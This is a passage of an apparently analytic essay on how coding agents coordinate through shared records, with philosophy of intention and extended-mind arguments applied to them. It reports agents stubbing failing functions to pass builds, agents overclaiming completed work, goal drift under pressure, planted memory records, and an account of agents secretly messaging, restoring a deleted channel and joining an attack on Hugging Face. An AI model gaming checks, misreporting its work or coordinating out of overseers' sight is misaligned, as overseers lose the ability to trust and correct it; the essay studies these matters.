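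Running every test after every change would take too long, so Carlini's harness offered a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when its own change had broken something, but different agents got different samples. If the samples are independent, 16 agents running 10% each together cover about 81% of the tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

### When nobody takes the hard part

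After Cursor removed the locks, the agents still had equal status and chose their own tasks, and they avoided difficult ones in favour of small, safe changes. According to Lin, no agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for making a whole feature work, and the project went for long periods without progress.

Insects also tend to continue where the existing structure makes the next step easy. Paper wasps are about ten times as likely to add a cell to their nest where there are already three walls as where there are only two, according to Theraulaz and Bonabeau. This helps the wasps because they finish one row before starting another, so the nest grows evenly. But a series of easy steps may never produce a browser if some parts require a large change before anything works.

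Cursor's remedy was to separate choosing the work from doing it:

- **Planners** study the program and create tasks. They can start further planners for particular areas.
- **Workers** each take one task and keep at it until it is finished. They don't coordinate with other workers or choose the project's priorities.
- **A judge** decides at the end of each cycle whether the work should continue. The next cycle then begins afresh.

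A worker can no longer skip a difficult task by choosing an easier one from elsewhere in the project. Lin says this arrangement solved most of the coordination problems, but he gives no figures for how much it improved progress. The team also changed prompts and models, and he considers the prompts more important than either the models or the harness. When he wrote, planners still did not start automatically when their tasks were complete, some agents ran far too long, and the system needed regular fresh starts to keep agents from drifting off course.

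Carlini's agents worked without a planner and usually took whichever problem seemed most obvious. The tests he provided determined much of what they could find to do. He gave some agents standing jobs that others might neglect, such as removing duplicate code, improving the design and writing documentation.

An agent may avoid the difficult part of its assigned task. When Sumner asked for every part of Bun to compile, some agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that contained errors, and others wrote long comments to justify temporary fixes. He told the reviewing agents to reject any fix that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says both habits stopped within a few hours.

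### When a false record reaches everyone

A false record in a shared store can mislead every agent at once, not just the later sessions of one agent. Suppose someone adds a wrong rule to `decisions.md` and nobody notices for an hour. If each agent translates five files an hour, a single agent would have five files to correct, while 16 agents would have 80. As with notes copied within a single run, agreement among the agents would not show that the rule was right.

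The Bun project depended on two shared guides. `PORTING.md`, which came out of a three-hour discussion between Sumner and Claude, explained how to express Zig code in Rust. `LIFETIMES.tsv` recorded how long the program should keep different pieces of data in memory, and two agents reviewed each proposed entry. There were then further reviews for contradictions between the guides, and Sumner read both guides himself.

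Before using the guides on all 1,448 files, he tried them on three. One agent translated each file, two others compared the translation with the Zig original and the guides, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers needed the original because a reviewer with only the guides would approve code that followed a mistaken rule.

A three-file trial is good at finding widespread errors. If a bad rule affects half of the files, a random sample of three will include at least one affected file with probability 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If the rule affects only 1% of files, the chance is about 3%. Reviews therefore had to continue during the main translation, where two agents checked every change.

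One of Bun's later faults came from an accurate record that no agent acted on. An agent had given a setting a temporary value of 64 in place of the original 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. No agent made the correction, so Bun could store only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, which was too few for some real projects. Unlike the comment, an entry in the task list would have assigned the correction to an agent.

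### What the agents produced

All three accounts come from people describing their own projects, and their employers sell coding tools or models. None compares the group with a single agent given the same number of tokens. The accounts show that many agents can build large programs from a shared store, but not how much working in parallel improved the result, apart from saving time.

Carlini's compiler can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, but it has to call GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Its own assembler and linker were still faulty, and the programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features and corrections frequently broke something else. Willison, a programmer who writes about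 AI tools, quotes an outside review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM. Lattner was generally impressed and compared the result to a competent textbook implementation.

Lin gives less evidence about the browser. He reports that new agents could still understand the code and make progress, but he includes no results from standard browser tests. In another Cursor experiment, agents took more than three weeks to move the company's own program from one interface library to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The new version passed automated tests but still needed careful review.

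Sumner reports that the Rust version of Bun passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms, with none deleted or skipped, before he merged it. By July 2026 he knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced and the tests had missed, all of which the team had fixed. Anthropic had also begun shipping the new version inside Claude Code, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own installation.

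Bun's agents also had more help than the other two groups. They could compare every file with a working original, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output and changing the instructions when something went wrong.

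## Judging whether the system has intentions

All 16 sessions of the translation work towards the same result, a Kotlin program that behaves exactly as the Java one did. The system may intend to finish the job, or a model may simply read `GOAL.md` at the start of every session and respond to it as it would to any other text. These explanations predict different behaviour if someone edits the file, deletes the reasons for a decision or replaces the model.

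### Having a plan and following one

A recipe is a plan for making soup, but nobody intends to make the soup until a cook decides to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory of action is that an agent's own mental states cause its intentional actions. Some beings, according to the same entry, seem to be agents but can't act intentionally, so evidence that a system acts doesn't show that it intends anything.

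*AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes an agent's files more or less at face value. The files record beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary language, and the model uses them to decide what to do, much as people in everyday psychology act on their beliefs, desires and plans. But a file called `plan.md` could sit in storage without affecting anything, so judging whether it works as an intention requires checking what effect it has on the agent's behavior.

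Philosophers disagree about how much a system's behaviour can show about its intentions. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea contrasts instrumentalist accounts, on which a system has goals if its behaviour fits the right pattern, with realist accounts, which require certain kinds of internal representations. He argues that a realist account should also require some unity of purpose. The tests below mostly concern behaviour, so they can support an instrumentalist verdict more easily than a realist one.

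### Bratman's account

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known description of what intentions do in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises his distinction between a desire, which is a preference for some state of affairs, and an intention, which is a commitment to a course of action. For example, someone who decides in the morning to buy a book on the way home no longer asks whether to go. She works out which bus passes the shop and turns down an invitation to a drink that would keep her until after it closes.

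Her intention is stable, settles a question, prompts reasoning about means and excludes conflicting options. Something in the translation's records corresponds to each of these features:

| What an intention does | Counterpart in the records | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stays stable over time | `GOAL.md`, which every session reads | A summary changes or drops part of it |
| Settles a question | D1, which keeps the names of public functions | A later session reopens the question |
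| Prompts reasoning about means | "Next: file 106" | The agent starts without checking what the file needs |
| Excludes conflicting options | "Do not add features" | The agent adds one while fixing something else |

The system does best on reasoning about means. When the handover note names a file, the agent works out which other files it depends on, which test covers it and which earlier failures are relevant.

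Stability is harder to judge, because a file stays the same until someone edits it, whether or not the agent has an intention. In Bratman's tradition, a person resists reconsidering an intention without good cause but can still revise it through deliberation. The agent in session 9 did something similar when it replaced D5 because the company had changed its build server. If it had kept to D5 after learning about the new server, it would have behaved less like someone with an intention, even though it would have been more persistent.

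The case that the system has intentions is weakest when it comes to excluding options. *Beyond Deliberation*, a proposal about how memory changes intentions, explains that a standing intention tends to remove inconsistent options before a person works out how attractive they are. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that agents sometimes break a requirement that is still in their context. When the model doesn't exclude an option, the system still can if its harness rejects the change, as Bernstein does when an agent tries to mark a feature as passing without a successful check.

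Bratman's idea led to the belief-desire-intention framework, which computer scientists have long used to build agents. Cohen and Levesque formalized the idea in 1990, defining intention as choice together with commitment. Agents built this way stored their intentions in a dedicated component. A language model has no such component, so any intention would have to come from the combination of its weights, the harness and the records.

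### Agency as a series of next steps

The philosopher Chandra Sripada offers a rival account, valuationism, in which intentions explain little. It holds that at each decision, a person consults representations of how valuable the available actions are and picks one. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* criticises this view and cites Sripada's 2025 paper as an example of it. On this view, people keep working on a long project because the values they assign to actions stay much the same from one choice to the next. Memory supplies facts about the world and the likely results of different actions.

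The account allows that people plan. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that a complex agent that learns from rewards can plan, deliberate and control its impulses, and that these abilities arise from the values it has learned. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, distinguishes the role of value in deciding from its role in learning. A habit of planning ahead could therefore be worth having even if a particular plan brings no immediate reward.

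An agent without persistent memory seems to fit this account well. Its weights stay fixed, and the goal and file list change little between calls, so its choices can be consistent without a lasting intention. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model compares values when it responds.

The hardest case for valuationism is an unpleasant job that one can always put off. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* gives the example of someone who has to do an unpleasant task before Friday and could delay it on any day from Monday to Thursday. Each delay increases the risk that something will get in the way.

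Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose the task costs 10 units of effort, missing it costs 40, each day's delay brings a 5% chance of missing it, and the person gives any future cost half the weight of a present one. If she waits until Thursday, her expected cost, without that discount, is:

0.95³ × 10 + (1 − 0.95³) × 40 ≈ 14.3

So she would do better to act on Monday, at a cost of 10. But on Monday the cost of waiting feels like half of 14.3, or about 7.1, so she waits. She reaches the same conclusion on Tuesday and Wednesday. A person who has already decided to act on Monday, and doesn't reconsider, avoids this repeated delay.

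Psychologists have found that people can plan such a task for early in the week and then do it. The paper considers three ways a theory based on learned values might explain this. Doing the task early might show that it wasn't really a burden for that person. The person might have learned a general policy that accounts for the rising risk. Or the person might have rehearsed the early action in imagination and linked its steps into one sequence. The paper argues that all three explanations fail because they still treat every decision as a choice about the next step. Sripada could answer that the general policy is enough, since people can learn to give weight to keeping plans. Sripada would then come close to conceding that intentions matter, while still explaining them by their value.

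The translation task creates a similar temptation, because running all 612 tests takes time and the agent could always translate one more file first. If the handover note reads "run the full tests after file 105", a developer can give later sessions reasons to postpone the tests and see whether they still run them on time. A model that reconsiders the choice from scratch should postpone the tests more often as they become slower.

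*Beyond Deliberation* combines the two accounts. Someone might choose a career, never reconsider, and find months later that the plan no longer motivates her. Her memories may have changed the plan's appeal or made it less specific. An intention to take a particular job could become an intention to have a certain kind of career, so that a job she had ruled out becomes acceptable.

The model's records can change in this way between sessions, although the model can't. If repeated summaries turned D1 from "keep the names of all public functions" into "keep names consistent", a later session could rename every function and still comply with D1. Chen and colleagues describe a related effect, Governance Decay, in which compaction contributes to goal drift by silently erasing text.

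### Wanting as steering past obstacles

Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a simpler standard in *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023). He says an AI system wants something in the "behaviourist sense" if it keeps returning to a target whatever obstacles it meets. He makes no claim about feelings or other internal states. He also argues that wanting in this sense and being able to complete long tasks are more or less the same thing, because long tasks are full of surprises and a system that changed its target at each one would rarely finish.

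The translation meets this standard at least in part. When the Kotlin date class made reminders late, the agent restored the Java class and carried on towards a working program. The end of a session is also an obstacle, and the system got past it 15 times. The standard is useful in practice too, because someone deciding how securely to lock a folder needs to know whether the agent will look for another way in, and can set aside questions about its inner life.

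Soares's claim that *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* is harder to defend when the system can follow a written plan. He gives a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing as an example of a task that AI systems found hard. A commenter on his post replied that a writer can first note down what will happen and then add hints of it while writing. Each step is ordinary, and the writer needs only the note, rather than a persistent drive towards the ending. The commenter expects more powerful systems to want things in Soares's sense but thinks he overstates the connection. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion holds that suitably trained models placed in a harness already want things to some degree.

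Much of this disagreement depends on whether "the system" means the model alone or the model together with its harness and external store. When called, the model produces the next step, and it does nothing more unless it is called again. With the harness and store included, the system can continue a task after crashes, failed tests and full contexts. Notes in the store can give this larger system the persistence that the model lacks.

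An agent's behaviour can also leave its target unclear. An agent that wants a faithful translation and one that wants every test to pass will do the same things on most files. They will act differently only when a function could pass its test by returning a fixed value. To identify an agent's target, a developer has to create situations in which the likely targets require different actions.

### A note as a command, as evidence or as a commitment

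Leonard Shelby, the main character of Christopher Nolan's film *Memento*, can't form new long-term memories and uses notes and photographs to pursue a man. In *Memory and Commitment to Do*, the philosopher Grünbaum uses him to argue that written notes can't replace intentions. If Shelby finds a note that reads "Find him and kill him", he can't tell whether it expresses an intention he has yet to carry out, one he has already carried out, an order for somebody else or a description of some fact.

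Grünbaum's argument has four steps:

1. A person who resumes an interrupted task, such as assembling a wardrobe after lunch, doesn't decide all over again whether to do it.
2. The commitment must therefore have stayed in memory, together with a description of the task.
3. A note contains only a description. Its reader has to work out what it means and then decide whether to act.
4. An agent that relied on notes alone would reconsider too often for its intentions to be stable.

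Grünbaum argues that writing the notes inside Shelby's brain would make no difference, because Shelby would still have to interpret them. Remembering a commitment, by contrast, means being committed again, as a standing state becomes active. Grünbaum concludes that calendars and electronic reminders are not enough for an agent without this kind of internal memory.

An agent could treat the note "Next: file 106" as a command, as evidence of what an earlier session thought best, or as a commitment. Suppose file 106 turns out to need file 120, which is unfinished. An agent that treats the note as a command starts on file 106 anyway. If it treats the note as evidence, it concludes that the earlier session was mistaken and picks any file that is ready. If it treats the note as a commitment, it translates file 120 because file 106 needs it, then returns to file 106.

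Good records remove much of Shelby's confusion, because they let the agent tell an open task from a completed one. Grünbaum could still object that the agent has to decide whether to do the task, but that depends on which agent is reading the record. A model trained to follow instructions may begin work without weighing whether the translation is worthwhile. In that case, its weights and the harness provide a lasting readiness to act, and the record specifies which file to act on.

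An agent's readiness to follow its notes differs from commitment because it may extend to almost any text in the right place. Grünbaum expects an agent with notes to reconsider too much, but the success of planted records in *MemPoison* suggests that models can reconsider too little, following a note that conflicts with everything else they are doing. A person's commitments support one another, so a forged entry in her diary would look out of place.

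*Empty Commitments* (2026) notes that, in speech act theory, a promise is defective if the person who makes it can't carry it out. If session 7 ends with "I will check the date code tomorrow", the check can't happen unless the harness starts another session. The paper also describes how computer scientists first treated commitment as an agent's persistence in its own intentions, and later as a relation between agents. They distinguished what an agent can commit itself to from what it can commit others to. A handover note fits the later idea better, since one session writes it and another has to do the work. A written commitment also isn't good evidence of future behaviour, as the paper cites studies in which agents accepted instructions and then broke them, or claimed to have completed more work than they had.

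### Reminders for people with impaired memory

Shelby is fictional, but real people with damaged memories also rely on external reminders. In a randomized trial published in 2001, Wilson and colleagues tested pagers with 143 people aged 8 to 83 who had problems with memory, planning or attention. Most had suffered a head injury or a stroke. The pager reminded them of everyday tasks such as taking medicine or keeping an appointment. After a two-week baseline, one group used a pager for seven weeks while the other waited, and then they switched. More than 80% of those who completed the trial were significantly more successful at these tasks with the pager than at baseline.

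An external cue can therefore be enough for people to complete tasks they would otherwise forget. The trial doesn't show whether they took a message as a command, as evidence or as a reminder of a commitment, because it measured only completed tasks. Most participants kept some of the improvement seven weeks after they returned the pager. They may have formed habits, which a model with fixed weights can't form.

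Craver and colleagues (2014) studied a different kind of loss, episodic amnesia, in which people can't recall particular events from their own lives. They argue that these people can still understand time and make choices with the future in mind, so they aren't trapped in the present the way Shelby seems to be. The evidence comes from very few people, but even a few clear cases would show that someone can care about the future without remembering past episodes. The evidence doesn't show that notes alone are enough, because these people keep their general knowledge, their values and many of their habits.

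Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares language models with people who have dense anterograde amnesia, the inability to learn new things. He suggests that such a person could do simple office work from written instructions but would struggle with the small exceptions that most jobs involve. The condition is rare in its pure form, and Herd recalls that most of the clinical literature was about two patients when he studied it.

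### Changing the goal, the reasons or the model

A developer can look for intention-like behaviour by saving a copy of the translation after session 7 and starting session 8 from it many times. Some of these runs use the unchanged records for comparison. In the others, the developer makes one change:

| Change | The agent follows the altered record | The agent continues as before | The agent stops and asks |
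|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the goal | The current text determines the target | The finished work or the other records also carry the old goal | The agent checks the goal against its other records |
| Remove the reason for D1, then translate the last Java file | It keeps or drops D1 according to the wording alone | It recovers the reason from the code | It notices that it can't tell whether D1 still applies |
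| Replace the model | The new model follows the records much as the old one did | Not applicable | The new model finds the records unclear |

The last row also requires comparing the new model's goal and methods with the old model's. If the new model pursues the same goal by different methods, the goal was in the records and the methods were partly in the old model's weights. If it pursues a different goal, the old model must have been supplying something that was not in the records.

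No single result would prove that the system has an intention. If the agent follows a new goal at once, it may just be obeying instructions, and if it ignores the goal, it may have failed to read it. The best evidence would be an agent that keeps to its goal under irrelevant pressure, finds new means when the old ones fail, and revises a decision when the recorded reason for it no longer applies.

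A test should also include changes to the agent's beliefs that leave its stated goal the same. Herd points out that an agent told to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people, and store this conclusion. The agent would then act very differently, even though its stated goal had not changed.

### Experiments on goal drift

Research on goal drift, a change in what an agent pursues over a long task, comes closest to this procedure. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models act as portfolio managers at an invented firm, Apex Capital. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The researchers then used news reports and emails to push the models towards the opposite goal, such as maximising profit, without ordering them to change. Like Soares, they judged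 the agents by their behaviour and made no claims about the agents' internal states.

They measured drift from the share of the available budget that an agent invested in line with its goal. Let φ_b be this share in an undisturbed run and φ_e the share under test. The drift score is:

*GD* = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly when undisturbed and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. The researchers tested four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), with 20 random variations of each condition.

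When the instructions stated the goal plainly, scores after 30 steps of pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". The wording of a record can therefore determine whether an agent keeps its goal under pressure.

Even perfect persistence doesn't show that an agent holds a goal, because it may only be repeating its earlier moves. Arike and colleagues distinguished holding a goal from repetition by telling agents to pursue profit for a time as a means of reducing emissions later. The agent had to notice when it had met a set condition, then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but it sometimes failed to sell a few it already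 held after the longest profit phase, which lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. All the models were more likely to keep wrong investments than to make new ones.

The researchers ran three further tests to find the cause of the drift. First, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. Next, they replaced the agents' earlier responses with random strings. Drift rose with the number of such responses, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern in their context, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Finally, they swapped the histories of the strongest and weakest models. GPT-4o mini drifted less after a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Sonnet began to drift after one written by GPT-4o mini, but these differences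 were usually not significant either.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models, ten times per condition. The newer models all resisted 30 steps of pressure almost perfectly, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. But when they took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps, several continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder version that began with 32 steps of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

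The takeover resembles the test of replacing the model, and the result suggests that an agent's goal does not depend on its instructions alone. The instructions had not changed, but the history of the earlier model's actions altered what the new model did. Some models correctly identified the goal but failed to act on it. They put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental ones that the earlier model had bought. This seems to fit Grünbaum's distinction between representing a goal and being committed to it, although unclear instructions explain part of the failure. GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve it.

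Menon and colleagues also changed the goal during a run. After a model had spent 15 steps maximising profit, they edited its original instructions to make low emissions the goal, with no message announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. Models can respond differently to the same edit, so a developer can't tell from the text alone which goal the system will pursue.

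In a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, most newer models recovered much better from an inherited history. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler choices may have helped. Each condition in this simulation had only five runs.

These experiments kept the history in the context, whereas an agent that resumes from records may see only a short note. After a reset, the agent would no longer see hundreds of wrong trades, but a note such as "we now focus on emissions" could still preserve the drift. Neither group tested what happens when an agent can see a decision but not the reasons for it. That test matters most for Bratman's account, because it would show whether an agent can tell when to reconsider.

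*ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 real coding sessions to measure drift in how an assistant presents itself across compaction, with 25 questions on topics such as its identity, experience and preferences. Drift appeared by the earliest point measured and persisted after compaction, so shortening a history doesn't necessarily restore the original behaviour. However, an agent could describe itself differently while keeping the same goal, and continue translating files exactly as before.

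### Patel and Thompson on the July 2026 case

The dispute became public after the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents shared messages and many joined an attack on Hugging Face. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel described a series of secret "civilizations" and wrote that agents with hopeless tasks became "giddy with excitement" when they found messages from others. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a similar account in *Import AI 471*, describing a culture of cooperation in which agents altered their own goals together and some sacrificed themselves.

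Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, objected in September 2026, mainly to Patel's use of the word "conspiracy". He argued that the agents were writing things down, which is the only way a language model can operate. Even within one answer, the model produces each token by going back over the text so far. He sees no evidence that agents have volition, motivation or morality of their own, and says that OpenAI gave them their goal and failed to set adequate limits. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that Patel anthropomorphises the agents, and would prefer the dry style of an accident report.

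Thompson is right about the excited messages. A model can produce "OH MY GOD" in a suitable context whether or not anything in it resembles excitement, so the words are weak evidence of its state. But his point about tokens doesn't rule out intentions, because external storage can keep a plan stable across millions of calls. The agents also got past one barrier after another, which counts as wanting in Soares's sense even if OpenAI supplied the target. Thompson denies that they have volition, so he must mean something more demanding by the word.

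Patel's own account includes a rough version of the test of removing records. In early July, OpenAI repaired the software that the agents had been using as a message board and unknowingly deleted their messages. By the night of July 8, an agent had found another way to leave messages there, and others joined in. The deleted messages can't have prompted this. Patel also reports that training had rewarded earlier agents for using the board, because it raised their scores. The practice could have returned because the agents had learned to look for such channels, or simply because they faced the same hopeless tasks in the same surroundings. Sripada's account would fit either explanation, and neither requires a lasting plan to conspire. To show that the agents had such a plan, an investigator would need evidence that they kept to it when it no longer helped their scores.

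## Judging whose beliefs the records express

An agent that acts on a goal also needs information about its situation, much of which is in its records. When session 8 of the translation begins, `failed.md` contains entry F9, a report that a Kotlin date class made payment reminders fall due a day late. From then on, the agent avoids that class. If an engineer did this after reading her own notes, her colleagues would say she believed the class causes the fault. In the agent's case, it is unclear what the believer would be. The model's weights have not changed since before the project, session 7 is over, and a text file can't believe anything by itself.

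### Otto's notebook

The philosophy paper *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a belief can exist partly outside the head. It starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining it turning takes about 1,000. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers count this as part of the player's thinking because, under what is now known as the parity principle, a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it.

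In Clark and Chalmers's main example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. She believed this before she recalled it, since people hold most of their beliefs even when they aren't thinking about them. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes to 53rd Street too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked.

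Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. They argue that this view adds a pointless step to every explanation of his actions, because he always uses the notebook. They also imagine a twin whose body and brain are identical to Otto's but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin goes to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside them differs.

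The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this argument's claim about processes outside the brain from its claim about beliefs, which she considers more contentious. A developer could likewise accept that running `check.sh` is part of how the agent works out whether a file is correct, but deny that `failed.md` contains any of the agent's beliefs.

### Four conditions for a progress file

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. They consider the first three crucial, but the fourth arguable because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

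| Condition | Otto's notebook | The translation's records |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Met by files that the harness loads in every session, less clearly by files the agent has to open |
| Easy access | He finds the address without difficulty | Met by a short handover note, but not by an event log of three million tokens |
| Automatic endorsement | He believes what he reads | Often not met, because the agent tests the work against the note |
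| Past endorsement | He accepted the information when he wrote it down | Met by entries based on a session's own tests, but not by planted text |

The harness puts the main records into the context at the start of every session, so the agent consults them more regularly than Otto consults his notebook. The case is weaker for records that the agent has to fetch. Before training, the model in Memex fetched a saved item only about once per task. Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to attribute a lasting belief to someone who consulted a book once.

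Access to a belief doesn't have to be fast. Clark and Chalmers describe Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory has a poor connection to the rest of her brain. They say she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street, provided she can recall it without a great struggle. The delay of a tool call that opens a file doesn't rule out belief either. Interruptions in access don't matter much, since Inga keeps her beliefs while she sleeps and Otto keeps his in the shower. By the same reasoning, an agent could have beliefs between sessions, when no call to the model is running.

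The fourth condition distinguishes F9, which session 7 wrote after a failed test, from an attacker's comment that a session copied without assessing it. Without that condition, planted text would become the agent's belief as soon as a later session accepted it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something another person had added to his notebook, but give no definite answer.

### Trusting a record and checking it

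Automatically endorsing stored records conflicts with good practice. Otto believes the address he reads in his notebook, but the translation agent runs all 612 tests even after reading that they pass. A careful developer labels entries with their sources and has the agent check the important ones, which makes the records less like Otto's notebook. An agent that accepted everything in its store would resemble Otto most, but an outsider could easily mislead it.

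In session 8, however, the agent runs the tests but accepts F9 without checking it. Otto's case therefore gives more support to the claim that the agent believes F9 than to the claim that it believes the tests pass. Oddly, this means that if the developer later adds an automatic check of F9, the entry stops expressing a belief, even though its wording and accuracy stay the same.

The philosopher Michaelian (2012) argues in *Is external memory memory?* that people do not automatically trust their own memories. They judge where an apparent memory probably came from and how easily it came to mind, and they reject many of them. Human memory also fails two of the other three conditions, because much of what it stores is out of reach at any given moment and people remember many things they never believed. Only constant availability fits the research on human memory.

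Michaelian proposes a revised list that requires the agent to have constant access to the resource, be able to reach at least some of the information, decide whether to accept what it retrieves, and store information according to its relevance. Otto still meets these conditions, and so does an agent that checks its records, so the list no longer conflicts with good practice. But Michaelian considers even the revised list inadequate because it leaves out what memory is for.

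### Part of a mind or only a tool

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark and Chalmers of confusing what affects thinking with what is part of it. They joke that, by that reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. F9 likewise affects the agent's choice of date class, but this alone doesn't make a text file part of a mind.

The philosopher Andy Clark replies that being connected isn't enough, and the external part must also do the right job within the whole system. The pencil doesn't think by itself, but neither does a single brain region. He adds that a Martian might store its memories as exact grids of dots, unlike a human brain, and still remember things.

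Adams and Aizawa also object that the marks in a notebook get their meaning from readers, whereas a person's thoughts have meaning of their own. The objection could apply more widely to an agent than to Otto, because a model learns from text that people wrote, so its internal states may also get their meaning from people. In that case neither the file nor the model has beliefs in the full sense, wherever one draws the boundary of the system. If the model's states do have their own meaning, the objection still applies to the file, and F9 expresses a belief only while a session is using it.

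Robert Rupert, another philosopher, accepts that people depend heavily on external resources but denies that those resources become part of their minds. According to Michaelian, Rupert treats external memory as a different kind of thing from internal memory, with its own explanation.

The test of emptying the store can't settle this dispute, because it shows only that the agent depends on its records, which both sides accept. Clark and Chalmers observe that removing an external part reduces a person's abilities, just as losing part of the brain would. But Rupert would expect the same decline, since a carpenter also does worse work without a saw.

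### Whether external memory is memory

Michaelian compares what the two kinds of memory do. In a standard experiment, people who study a list of related words such as "bed", "dream" and "pyjamas" often later remember "sleep", which wasn't on the list. Human memory changes information when it stores it and again when it retrieves it. It also draws on the same brain network people use to imagine the future. Michaelian concludes that the function of human memory is to construct useful representations, and that it preserves information only as a means to that end.

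A notebook preserves exact copies, including items that are nearly identical, unrelated to anything else or unused for years. Michaelian considers this a different function from that of biological memory, so he concludes that external memory is not a kind of memory. He does not think this refutes the extended mind. Exact preservation would count as a mental ability if the brain did it, so by the parity principle a notebook could still be part of Otto's mind.

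The translation's file list fits Michaelian's account well, since it holds 240 similar entries that a person would soon confuse. Notes that a model rewrites are a harder case. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, models repeatedly rewrote stored memories, and some plans ended up recorded as facts. Anthropic's dreaming feature builds a new store from many past sessions. Michaelian limits his conclusion to existing external memories and allows that others might imitate the brain. A store that a model constantly reworks imitates the brain to some degree, although developers usually want records to stay accurate.

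Martin and colleagues use Michaelian's work to argue that the visible marks in their navigation experiments served as external memory. They follow Sims and Kiverstein (2021), in *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind*, and reduce his requirements to three properties:

- **Value.** Memory should improve decisions, and agents earned more reward when they could see the marks.
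- **Change.** Memories can change, as the agent's own fading trail did.
- **Selection.** Some process determines which memories are relevant, and in these experiments learning gradually did so.

The painted paths and landmarks helped even though they never changed, so Martin and colleagues suggest that the second requirement may need refinement. They do not address Michaelian's conclusion that external memory isn't memory, so having the three properties doesn't mean he would accept their marks as memory. A progress file and a shopping list could both have all three, so the properties help to identify useful external storage but not whether it contains beliefs.

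Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, objects to Clark and Chalmers treating Inga's memory as a notebook inside her head, and suggests that remembering may be better understood as a kind of action. On this view, entry F9 isn't a memory while it is stored on disk. At most, session 8 remembers something when it reads and uses the entry.

### Records as testimony

F9 could also be a report from one session to another. In 2015 the philosopher David James Barnett examined a similar view of human memory, which he called the diary model. In this model, memory gives a person evidence of what she used to think, as an old diary would, and she infers what is true from that evidence. Barnett rejected the model because memories and diaries play different roles in a person's psychology. Someone who remembers an address normally relies on it without considering whether her earlier self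 was trustworthy.

An agent is like the reader of a diary. Session 8 never saw the late reminders and has only the text of F9. It should trust that text only as far as session 7 was a reliable witness. This is why records need dates and sources, and why a session should separate what it observed from what it concluded.

It also explains why repeated entries may add nothing. In an earlier example, session 4 misspelled a folder's name and recorded that the payment code had no tests. Suppose one part of the program in ten really has no tests, a search always reports this correctly, and a search overlooks existing tests 5% of the time. After one report that there are no tests, the probability that there are none is:

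0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

After three independent reports it is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05³) ≈ 0.999

If sessions 5 and 6 only copied the first report, the probability stays at 0.69.

Clark and Chalmers reply that saying Otto learns the address by reading it assumes that the notebook lies outside him, which is the point in dispute. If the model and the store form one system, F9 moves from one part of that system to another, much as a memory does in Inga's brain.

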